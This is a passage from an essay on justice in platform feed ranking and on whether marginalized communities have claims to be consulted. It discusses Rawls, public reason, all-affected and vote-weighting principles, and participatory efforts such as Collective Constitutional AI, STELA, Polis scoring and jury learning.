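
Gabriel adds that justice still constrains institutions outside the basic structure. Rawls didn't count the media as part of that structure, but thought they must not undermine the fair value of citizens' political liberties. By analogy, a platform might be free to favour funny videos over dull ones but not to make one community's political posts much harder to find. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) points out that anyone who borrows from Rawls may also face the criticisms made of him.

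Lazar avoids the problem of the basic structure by starting from communication. Platforms distribute attention, which is scarce, so he thinks they need principles of justice for distributing it. He proposes fair equality of opportunity for authors, meaning that talent and effort may affect who finds an audience but morally irrelevant traits may not. He departs from Rawls on readers, giving priority to structurally marginalized groups instead of whoever is worst off. A rich man whose feed is full of scams could be among the worst-off users, but Lazar is more concerned with people who get a worse feed because of their group's position in society.

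Lazar applies the same principles to burdens. Platforms often leave users to block their own harassers, which puts the work on the victims, many of whom belong to already disadvantaged groups. This is a good argument for stronger platform enforcement. But he says he can't defend his priority for marginalized groups at length, and he allows platforms to trade authors' interests against readers'. So two platforms could both accept his theory and choose very different values of λ.

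### From contested fairness to consultation

Binns's paper on political philosophy does not say whom a platform should consult, or that it should consult anyone. Jia and colleagues go straight from citing it to calling for marginalized communities' input. That step needs an argument, which might run as follows:

1. Choosing a fairness metric requires value judgements.
2. The data do not contain those judgements.
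3. The people whom a ranking affects have relevant knowledge, or a right to judge.
4. So the platform should consult them.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) supports the first premise. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. The man seems to appeal to individual fairness, or treating similar people alike, while the employer appeals to fairness between groups. Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions rather than from rival principles. For example, if discrimination held back the women's careers, equal qualifications on paper may not show equal ability. An organization that picks a metric therefore has to defend the assumptions behind it.

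The second premise is true of most data sets, but a platform can collect value judgements too. Binns describes a project that learned which people count as similar from the judgements of a panel of ethical experts. The resulting data contain the panel's values, and someone had to choose the panel. A platform could instead infer its users' values from what they click on, but Lazar argues that users' preferences are partly a product of the platforms they use, and that serving those preferences led to engagement ranking.

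The expert panel also shows that the third premise needs its own defence, since someone could accept the first two and conclude that platforms should hire philosophers.

Affected people's knowledge only partly justifies giving them a say in the decision. Members of the bereavement group know what a stranger's attention is worth to them, and speakers of a dialect know which insults are friendly, but a researcher could learn these things from interviews without giving anyone a say. Affected people also know their own losses better than they know other people's gains. The bereavement group can't tell how much hostility the new ranking prevents elsewhere, and most participants in the Google workshops dismissed small statistical gaps that can add up to thousands of lost posts.

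Gabriel cites Langdon Winner's argument that a great enough impact from a technology entitles citizens to be consulted and to influence decisions about it, regardless of who knows most. Otherwise, they cede too much control over the future to private companies. One objection is that this leaves people and companies too little room to experiment. Gabriel answers that individual freedom also needs protection from technologies that others impose. Lazar adds that many questions about how to govern public communication have no definitive answer and "can only be decided", so it matters a great deal who decides them.

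These are good arguments for giving the public a say, but they apply to citizens in general and don't show that marginalized communities have a stronger claim than anyone else. A stronger claim would have to rest on something more, such as what these communities know or how often institutions have overlooked them. Another basis is Fraser's division of justice into distribution, recognition and representation, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws on. For Fraser, representation means having a political voice, so a group that had its fair share of readers and respect could still suffer an injustice if it had no part in making the rules. Exactly who has a claim to be heard is a separate question.

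The two halves of the third premise also support different conclusions. If a platform should involve affected people because of what they know, it has done enough once it has listened carefully and learned from them. But listening isn't enough if those people have a right to judge, because the platform could hear every objection, ignore them all, and make the decision alone.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

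Consultation can also produce conflicting answers, and the platform then needs some way to choose between them. Binns (2017) offers one in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to someone who may impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. This raises the question of whose standards apply. If the company's standards apply, accountability becomes a formality, but if the affected person's apply, anyone with unusual views could reject even a careful and accurate system.

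Binns's solution is public reason, an idea Rawls, Habermas and others developed for laws. It requires rules to rest on reasons that all reasonable people could accept despite their deep disagreements. In David Estlund's example, even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, that would not make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

Suppose the author of the angry post about closed polling places asks why it lost readers. The platform could give several reasons:

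- Calm posts bring in more advertising money. This is a private goal, and Gabriel argues that private goals alone can't justify using AI in certain public contexts.
- Threats frighten people out of politics. Nearly everyone could accept this reason, but the post contains no threat.
- The two parties ought to compromise. Many reasonable people reject this when a basic right is at stake.
- Angry posts make readers more hostile to the other party. This might be acceptable if there is good evidence that the anger itself has this effect.

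The test gives engineers more guidance than most theories of justice do. It would keep support for violence in the codebook, cast doubt on including opposition to bipartisanship, and require evidence for the penalty on emotion.

Binns applies the same standard to complaints. In his example, landlords used to favour a tenant because of his religion, and he loses this advantage when a fairer scoring system replaces them. The tenant can't object, because religion isn't a publicly acceptable reason for favouring someone in housing. Likewise, an author whose insults no longer get a boost from engagement ranking would need grounds for complaint other than losing readers.

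Binns answers two objections to his proposal. The first is that laws already impose public reason, and he replies that legislators can't foresee how each system will develop. The second is that some models are too opaque to explain. He replies that a company can still state its system's goal, and that people may decide not to accept a system nobody can explain.

He doesn't discuss the worry that the word "reasonable" can be used to exclude dissenters. Suppose 20 of 100 users reject a rule against heated language. If the platform decides that reasonable people prefer calm discussion, it can dismiss all 20 and report that every reasonable user accepts the rule. It is most likely to dismiss the people whom the rule burdens most.

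Lazar raises a related objection to a proposal by Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who want to encourage people to defend their views in terms of the common good. He expects privileged people to find this easier than those who want to overturn their privilege. He would rather have platforms promote enough tolerance and trust for people to listen to each other and accept decisions they dislike. His objection concerns how citizens talk, so it does not weaken Binns's demand that companies justify their rules publicly, but it counts against requiring users to put their complaints in the same terms.

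A defender of public reason could also define "reasonable" more broadly, to cover anyone willing to live with others on fair terms. The 20 dissenters would then count, as would both supporters and opponents of the voting law. But with more views included, fewer rules would pass, and the test would often fail to settle the disputes for which a platform needs it. Binns expects shared principles to emerge from reflection among equal citizens and does not commit to a particular list.

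Even a generous test shows only what people *could* accept. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish this hypothetical consent from tacit consent and from explicit consent, which people actually give. A company could carry out the whole test without speaking to any users. Its staff might reason carefully and still approve the ranking that brings more strangers to the bereavement group, because nothing in their data would suggest that the group's members don't want them there.

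## Who has a claim to be consulted

A platform that wants people's actual consent, rather than a guess at what they could accept, has to decide whom to ask. Binns argues that choosing a fairness metric takes value judgements. If setting a penalty for hostility does too, the result may depend on who makes those judgements.

An invented case helps compare the rival answers. A platform penalizes hostile political posts lightly and is considering a heavy penalty. Everyone currently rates the feed at 50 on a 100-point scale. Under the heavy penalty, 900 of every 1,000 users would rate it 2 points higher and the other 100 would rate it 8 points lower, an average gain of one point, as in the earlier example. These 100 belong to a marginalized group and are campaigning against a voting law, so many of their posts are angry.

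### Everyone whom the decision affects

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces this idea's appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can barely control.

It is hard to say who is affected by a decision, because the answer can depend on what is decided. Suppose the platform keeps the light penalty, so nobody's feed changes. On a narrow reading, the decision affected nobody and the platform had no one to ask. But if it had asked, it might have chosen the heavy penalty, which would have affected everyone. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) avoids this circle with a broad reading, which he first defended in 2007. It includes everyone who would probably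 be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

Goodin accepts the conclusion that everyone in the world should ideally vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited. On a global platform, people in a hundred countries would, oddly, help decide how to rank posts about an American voting law, even though most of them would never see such a post.

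Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. But random votes cancel out only on average. Suppose the affected users favour one option by 300 votes, and a million indifferent users each toss a coin. One option will typically lead by about 1,000 votes among the indifferent users, so the affected users will lose about 38 percent of the time. Goodin also acknowledges that including unaffected people is a concern if their votes lean one way.

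*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* offers a more basic criticism. It agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who should decide. *Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote. For a platform, such a limit might be the cap discussed earlier on wrongly downranked posts. This would be much easier to apply than a worldwide vote, but somebody would still have to decide which posts are harmless, and the campaigners and their opponents disagree about that.

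In the invented case, everyone has something at stake, so the principle gives everyone a vote. The heavy penalty wins by 900 to 100.

### Weighting people by their stake

That result seems unfair to the campaigners, who would each lose four times as much as anyone else would gain. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects them.

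Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person has a lot at stake in a different proposal, which they support, and a little at stake in the other two, which they oppose. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, so each person gets the outcome that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby argue from personal autonomy that people should jointly author the collective decisions that shape their lives, and that they have more control over their lives if their votes count most where they have the most at stake.

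They compare their proposal with two rivals. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who are worse off than justice allows. The table applies all these rules to the invented case. For Goodin and Tanasoca's rule, suppose each user has ten votes for ten decisions, the majority spread theirs evenly, and the campaigners use all of theirs on this one. In the last row, the campaigners' stakes count three times because the campaigners are worse off.

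| Voting rule | For the heavy penalty | For the light penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 900 | 100 | Heavy |
| Votes in proportion to stake | 900 × 2 = 1,800 | 100 × 8 = 800 | Heavy |
| Ten votes each to divide freely | 900 × 1 = 900 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | Light |
| Stakes, tripled for the worse off | 1,800 | 100 × 8 × 3 = 2,400 | Light |

If people vote for their own interests, weighting votes by stake produces the same winner as adding up everyone's gains and losses. In the second row, the campaigners would have to lose more than 18 points each to win the vote, which is the same threshold at which the average stops rising. So a minority's loss can go unnoticed under this rule, just as it can in an average.

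Angell and Huseby say they don't aim to maximize anything, and that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. That could justify counting the campaigners' stakes more heavily. But the campaigners win only if the platform multiplies their stakes by more than 2.25, so whoever sets the multiplier decides the outcome.

Giving everyone the same number of votes to divide among several decisions lets a minority win on what matters most to it, without anyone having to measure stakes. Angell and Huseby object that this equalizes voting power for its own sake, regardless of how much control it gives people over their lives. If each person has ten votes for ten decisions, a disabled transgender activist who is badly affected by five of them would have two votes for each, while a user with one grievance could put all ten votes on it. The scheme therefore works worst for people who face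 several kinds of disadvantage.

Angell and Huseby make two objections to giving the worse off extra votes. These voters may use the extra votes to support policies that leave them even worse off, and the scheme builds one theory of justice into the voting rules before anyone has voted on that theory. The second objection is stronger here, because users disagree about whether the campaigners are victims of injustice. Angell and Huseby's own rule also has a practical weakness, because the platform would need to know that the campaigners lose 8 points before it could weight their votes, and it would probably have to consult them to find out.

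### Representation for oppressed groups

Iris Marion Young doubted that equal procedures are enough in an unequal society. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that oppressed groups should have representation of their own. She did not extend this to privileged groups, whose views already dominate public life.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply Young's argument to AI. For Young, people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. They are oppressed when institutions stop them from developing their abilities or expressing their experience where others can listen. She describes five forms of oppression, which are exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

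Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's experience is treated as the norm, while other groups are either invisible or stereotyped. Like Fraser's point about decorum, it explains why giving the campaigners an ordinary vote may not be enough, because the 900 may sincerely see the heavy penalty as a matter of good manners.

Young proposed three remedies: resources for oppressed groups to organize, a requirement that decision-makers show they have considered the groups' proposals, and a veto for each group over policies that affect it directly. Her examples of such policies include reproductive rights for women and land use on Native American reservations. In the invented case, the platform would owe the campaigners' group a hearing and a reasoned answer, whatever the majority wanted.

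Deciding which groups qualify is difficult. In 1995, the philosopher Will Kymlicka objected that Young's list of oppressed groups seemed to include 80 percent of Americans. With so many groups represented, each is again a small minority. Instead of keeping a permanent list, a platform could ask which of the groups burdened by a particular rule have had no influence over it. Poor rural conservatives might then qualify for some decisions because they are poor and powerless, not because they are conservative.

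Wielinga and Buijsman add evidence that people care about being heard even when it changes nothing. In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Letting the group discuss and change the result made the process seem fairer, although 80 percent of groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Participants may simply have discovered that the original division was hard to improve. The study measured perceived fairness, which a platform could raise by inviting people to talk with no intention of changing anything.

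### What disadvantaged people can see

Standpoint theory offers a different reason to consult marginalized groups: they may know things that other people don't. In 1983, Nancy Hartsock adapted the idea from Marx, who thought workers could understand capitalism in ways its owners could not. Patricia Hill Collins later wrote about Black domestic workers, who saw white families from the inside without belonging to them.

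The philosopher Alison Wylie holds that people disadvantaged by a system may know some things about it better than others do, and that they reach a standpoint through reflection rather than being born with one. Her version of standpoint theory therefore avoids the implausible claim that disadvantage guarantees insight. It fits the earlier evidence that raters from outside a community often misjudge its dialect.

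Members of a group can also disagree. Suppose 60 percent of the campaigners' group oppose the heavy penalty, but 40 percent want it because they receive a lot of abuse. If the platform asks one representative, it will hear only one of these views and may assume the whole group shares it. A random panel of three would include nobody from the 40 percent about one time in five, and a panel of ten less than one time in a hundred.

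The campaigners' experience also does not make them experts on how the penalty affects everyone. Like the bereavement group, they know their own losses better than other people's gains. Standpoint theory therefore gives the platform a good reason to ask them what the score gets wrong and how losing readers harms them, but a much weaker reason to let them set the penalty.

### Who gets into the room

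The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò supports much of standpoint theory but criticizes a common way of applying it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and *Elite Capture* (2022), he describes how well-meaning people "defer" to whichever member of a marginalized group happens to be present. But the people who are present have usually had advantages that most of their group lack, such as a university education, so deferring to them can leave the rest of the group as unheard as before.

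Suppose the campaigners' group has 1,000 members, and 100 of them have the free time and contacts to join a panel. If 10 percent of those 100 receive daily abuse, compared with 40 percent of the other 900, the rate for the whole group is 37 percent. A platform that listens only to the members who can join a panel would estimate 10 percent.

Táíwò instead proposes judging a process by what it achieves. In Flint, Michigan, residents with lead in their tap water needed clean water more than respectful attention. They worked with outside scientists to prove the water was unsafe. For the platform, this would mean checking whether the campaigners' harmless posts were reaching their readers again, not just whether a campaigner sat on the panel.

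Institutions can also exploit the people they consult. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who warns that institutions may use marginalized people's knowledge mainly to benefit themselves. Institutions may also ask for testimony and then hold it to standards that nobody could meet. For example, people who describe everyday racist slights may have to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, letting them choose which issues to raise, and recording what they say so that others can check whether it made a difference. The two concede that some people may still feel unable to refuse, since the system could harm others if they stay silent.

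None of this settles whether a representative should belong to the group. Political scientists call it descriptive representation when representatives share the background or experiences of the people they represent. In a 1999 paper, Jane Mansbridge gives it a "contingent yes". It can have costs: it may suggest that all members of a group are alike, and voters may watch a representative less closely because she resembles them. She thinks the benefits are most likely to outweigh these costs in four situations:

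- The group has good reason to mistrust outsiders.
- Its interests on an issue are still unclear, even to its own members.
- Society has long treated its members as unfit to govern.
- Past discrimination has made the institution less legitimate in the group's eyes.

The second condition fits a hostility penalty especially well, because few users have thought about how strong one should be. A representative who shares the campaigners' experience can react to a proposal that no survey asked about. The argument weakens as views settle. Once most of a group's members agree on whether a word is an insult, the platform could learn as much from a survey as from a representative.

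How representatives are chosen matters too. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may more readily accept representatives they have elected, while a lottery may produce representatives who resemble them more. A lottery would also reduce the selection effect that worries Táíwò, if the platform pays enough for those chosen to serve.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

Rawls's thought experiment seems to avoid all these problems of selection. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, people behind his "veil of ignorance" don't know their own race, gender, abilities or social status. They can't favour their own group, so who takes part seems to matter less.

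Philosophers disagree about what people would choose. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the invented case, they would then keep the light penalty, because it leaves everyone at 50 while the heavy one leaves the campaigners at 42. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize the average, so they would choose the heavy penalty, which raises the average from 50 to 51.

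Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some members had fields with many trees and others had fields with few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the members with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

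The odds ratio in the table is the odds of choosing to help the worst-off with the veil divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50 percent chance to 72 percent.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game in real time | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
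| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced descriptions | Not significant | – |

The larger studies, which are the better guide, show a smaller but still substantial effect. The veil also made choices more stable. In study 2, Weidinger and colleagues assigned participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain by switching, 66 percent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of the others.

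The researchers attribute the effect mainly to thinking about fairness. In study 1, mentioning fairness explained 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and people who have just chosen to help the worst-off are likely to call that choice fair. It is also puzzling that the veil worked in study 4, where participants knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

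The experiments are good evidence that people are more willing to protect the worst-off when they don't know their own position, but they don't show that the veil would protect a marginalized group on a platform. In the experiments, the worst-off were players with few trees, and participants knew exactly whom each principle would help. On a platform, people behind the veil might think that campaigners would enjoy a calmer feed too, and so gain from the heavy penalty. They would then choose the heavy penalty under Rawls's rule as well as Harsanyi's, and the campaigners would still drop to 42.

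The game also assigned fields at random, so nobody could blame the players with the fewest trees, but many users would blame angry posters for losing readers and might feel less inclined to protect them. Weidinger and colleagues tested only two principles and suggest testing mixed ones, such as a guaranteed minimum for the worst-off combined with a high average. All their participants lived in the United Kingdom.

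So the veil can help a panel weigh losses it understands, but the platform must first learn about those losses from the people who bear them. Wielinga and Buijsman also object to using the veil as a substitute for participation, because the majority may take a minority's interests into account without ever letting the minority speak.

### Objections to consulting anyone

Some critics think that platforms and other companies should not consult the public more widely. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Himmelreich makes five objections to broader and deeper participation in AI governance. He argues that nothing about AI creates a special need for democratic approval, that participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it consumes resources in ways that create new injustices. He also thinks participation makes people overlook moral problems and is the wrong response to the injustices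 that motivate it.

Wielinga and Buijsman answer several of these points. Himmelreich holds that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers. They reply that social networks could not exist in their present form without their algorithms. On the objection about duplication, they point out that a law leaves many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that the public had agreed to replace translators with machines, and a law against threats wouldn't settle how far a platform should demote an angry post that contains no threat.

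The objection about resources is harder to answer. People with the least time and money find it hardest to take part, so a consultation can increase the influence of people who already have it. Paying participants helps, but it doesn't give them more time. If a platform made 200 ranking changes a year and each took half an hour to understand, a user would need 100 hours to understand them all. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight for similar reasons, though it suggests that AI could make it easier for people to deliberate together and contest decisions.

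The last objection is persuasive in the invented case, because giving everyone a vote would produce the outcome that harms the campaigners. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is unlikely to be enough. They think effective representation of oppressed groups would probably help, but offer little evidence. They also argue that people should have a voice even if outcomes don't improve. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. That could work alongside consultation, and it may be the better way to make rules that apply to every platform.

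In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but they consider eight common arguments against it to be misconceptions.

Platforms can also claim a right to set their own rules. Newspapers don't let readers vote on the front page, and users who dislike a feed can leave. Bernstein and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the First Amendment would allow the US government to influence the values in a ranking algorithm. The Supreme Court partly answered in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), writing that platforms make protected editorial choices when they apply their own content standards to a feed. It did not decide how the amendment treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed with a societal objective may therefore have stronger legal protection than one ranked purely by engagement,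 and an American law that put the penalty to a public vote might well fail.

But a platform with a legal right to decide alone may owe its users something. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some philosophers exempt private companies from Rawls's principles because these companies can't legally coerce anyone. Users are free to leave, but that freedom is worth less to some than to others. A campaigner who leaves loses the readers she was trying to reach, and her group can move elsewhere only if most of its members go together.

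### Which claims survive

The claim to be informed is the easiest to defend. People can't object to a penalty, or leave because of it, unless they know it exists. Telling people takes little effort, so the platform can inform everyone affected, even on Goodin's reading. Bernstein and colleagues raise the possibility that transparency would help bad actors game the algorithm. That is a reason to withhold some technical details, but not to hide what the platform penalizes or how heavily.

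People who may bear unusual losses, or whom the platform has often misunderstood, have the strongest claim to be heard. The platform must respond to what they say and keep listening after it decides. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* describes public contestation as a "backstop" against the exclusion of marginalized interests, including ones that nobody had imagined. In the invented case, the platform should ask the campaigners before it chooses. It might learn that most of their loss comes from the rule that penalizes emotion, and that it could drop this rule while keeping much of the benefit for everyone else.

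A claim to vote on the penalty is much weaker. The campaigners would be outvoted if votes counted equally, and someone would have to choose the weights if they didn't. Goodin notes that supermajority rules can protect entrenched minorities, but a group that makes up a tenth of voters can block a proposal only if passing it requires more than 90 percent support. Voting is more promising for setting limits that no ranking may cross. Bernstein and colleagues suggest settling conflicts between values with both democratic participation and a bill of rights. Voters could adopt a limit on wrongly downranked posts before anyone knew which community would need it.

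A group has a claim to a veto only in narrow cases. If ten groups each had a veto and each independently had a 20 percent chance of objecting to a given change, only about 11 percent of changes would pass, so the existing feed would usually stay in place, along with any harm it does. Vetoes would also conflict if one group opposed the heavy penalty and another needed it as protection from abuse. Young limited the veto to policies that affect a group directly, and a penalty on all hostile political posts affects everyone. A group has a better claim to veto a rule that counts its own reclaimed slur as an insult when members use it among themselves, since outsiders lose little if those posts aren't ranked lower.

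## What consultation has changed in practice

No large platform appears to have published a consultation with marginalized communities about which values its feed should penalize, or how heavily. But companies, researchers and one online community have consulted people about related questions, such as how a chatbot should answer and what a social network should forbid. These exercises differ in who took part and who had the final word, which matters because consultation is worth little if it can't change the decision. Few included any measure of whether people were better off afterwards.

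### How a random panel misses small groups

An obvious way to consult the public is to invite a random sample. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of the public and a platform draws a panel of 100 people. The chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The platform would need a panel of about 300 people for a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of the group. A panel of 1,000 would include about ten, too few to show what the group thinks. If six of the ten opposed a rule, the true share of opponents in the group could be from about 31 to 83 percent.

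Large panels also tend to split up for discussion. In Meta's Community Forums, participants deliberate in groups of eight to ten. In a random group of ten, a member of a community that makes up 1 percent of the population would be the only one about 91 percent of the time, and would have to explain that community's situation to nine outsiders.

Organizers can reserve places for small groups only if they know who belongs to each group. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. They balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter attracted more spam.

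### Asking marginalized groups separately

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) avoided the sampling problem by recruiting from particular groups. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two groups each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each participant received $150.

Four outside experts first each listed themes of hateful speech for one of the groups, and a language model generated conversations between a user and a chatbot on those themes. The researchers picked ambiguous examples, and participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them, and rated them again. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and four experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

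Bergman and colleagues compared the STELA rules with developers' published rules for three language models (Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2). They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. Impartiality accounted for 21 percent of the entries for the STELA rules, but 4 percent for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 percent of the STELA entries and 31 to 73 percent of each developer's.

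These differences partly reflect the method. Participants reacted to conversations about offensive speech, so they had little reason to bring up privacy or the long-term dangers of AI, which some of the developers' rules cover. The study had no comparison group of other Americans. Huang and colleagues' general sample also emphasized impartiality more than Anthropic's rules did, so the public in general, not just marginalized groups, may value impartiality more than developers do.

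The more specific rules are better evidence of what separate discussions add, because a random panel might never have proposed them. Latino participants didn't want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour.

The study stopped once it had produced the rules. Bergman and colleagues leave open how best to build them into a model and whether they would reduce harm to these groups more than developers' rules do.

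### From votes to a trained model

Huang and colleagues had participants propose rules for a model and vote on each other's proposals through Polis, an online tool in which people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and any that were irrelevant, hateful or unintelligible. They turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution" of 75 principles. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping the rest of the training the same.

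This design makes it possible to attribute differences between the models to the rules. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model on mathematics and general knowledge. The difference in bias was comparatively large for disability. That fits the public's rules, which included a principle that responses should be accessible to disabled people, while Anthropic's had no such principle.

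This is unusually good evidence that consultation changed a system. But the test measures stereotyped answers to set questions, so it doesn't show whether disabled people found the model more useful. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. The disability principle plausibly lowered the bias, but the experiment can't isolate its effect.

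The researchers started the vote with 21 examples of their own to show participants what a suitable statement looked like. One was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and another was that the AI should correct historical injustices. Neither appears among the 75 principles, probably because of the way Polis scores agreement.

### How Polis scores agreement

Polis sorts participants into groups whose members vote alike. It then calculates a statement's group-informed consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree:

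score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Suppose one group contains 90 percent of participants and the other 10 percent.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 74% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

The first statement wins an ordinary vote, but the second wins on the Polis score. The Polis score multiplies the groups' results without weighting them by size, so the small group's objection counts as much as the large group's approval.

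Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes their process as a kind of majority rule. Both descriptions can be right, because Polis protects clusters of opinion, and a marginalized group may not form one.

Suppose the small group's members vote like everyone else on most statements, and Polis spreads them evenly across two clusters. Agreement with the first statement is then 74 percent in both clusters, so its score rises to 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55. It now ranks above the second statement, which still scores 0.42, because the score no longer reflects the small group's objection, though that objection is as strong as before.

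This could easily happen, because Polis usually finds very few groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations, most with at least 100 participants. The software can report only two to five groups, and it reported two in about three quarters of cases. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The recalculated numbers aren't necessarily better, but the number of groups affects a statement's score. A statement with 80 percent support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

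The score is also better at blocking rules that a minority dislikes than at passing rules that a minority needs. Huang and colleagues used two clusters and a cut-off of about 0.72, so a statement needed roughly 85 percent agreement in both clusters. A statement supporting accessibility for disabled people passed because almost nobody objected. A need that other people dispute or have never thought about will rarely reach 85 percent.

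Other participants may not even see a statement that someone submits to Polis. People in open-ended Polis conversations typically vote on only about 15 percent of the statements, and the software selects which ones to show them. Gelauff worked out the weighting formula from the code. Other things being equal, a statement that its first ten voters all agree with gets 121 times the weight of one that ten voters all rejected, and more than 14,000 times the weight of one on which all ten passed. If speakers of a dialect proposed that a certain word isn't an insult between friends, outsiders who had never heard the word would pass, and the proposal might then be shown to very few people. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

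When people haven't voted on a statement, analysts commonly infer their votes statistically from their overall pattern of opinion, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. These inferences should be least accurate for people who agree with their cluster on most issues but not on the one that affects them.

Organizers can correct some of this. Polis lets them include statements about the participants, such as "I am disabled", and they could multiply agreement across the groups these statements identify instead of across clusters. Gelauff recommends that organizers run their own analysis once voting ends. But the correction works only if enough members of a small group take part and are willing to identify themselves.

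### Predicting how a jury would vote

Even a well-run vote produces only general rules, which a platform must then apply to millions of posts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to bring different groups' judgements into each decision. Michelle Lam, one of PolitiFeed's two lead authors, also worked on that paper.

The method uses posts that many people have rated to train a model that predicts how each of those people would rate a new post. A developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors to fill those seats, predicts their ratings, and combines the juries' results into one verdict.

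Suppose members of a group would rate a friendly use of a reclaimed slur at 1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else would rate it at 3. A jury of twelve with one member from the group gives an average of (1 × 1 + 11 × 3)/12 = 2.8. With six members from the group, the average falls to 2.0. A platform that penalizes anything above 2.5 would push the post down with the first jury but not with the second.

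Jury learning can be applied to every post, whereas no real panel could consider them all. It also shows whose judgements count, a choice that an ordinary classifier hides, so anyone who sees the list of seats can object to it. But the people whose judgements are modelled never see the post, so they can't discuss it, change their minds, or complain that the model has misjudged them. The developer also decides how the seats are allocated. Jury learning therefore represents people's judgements, but a platform would still need to consult them about who sits on the jury.

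### Companies that keep the final decision

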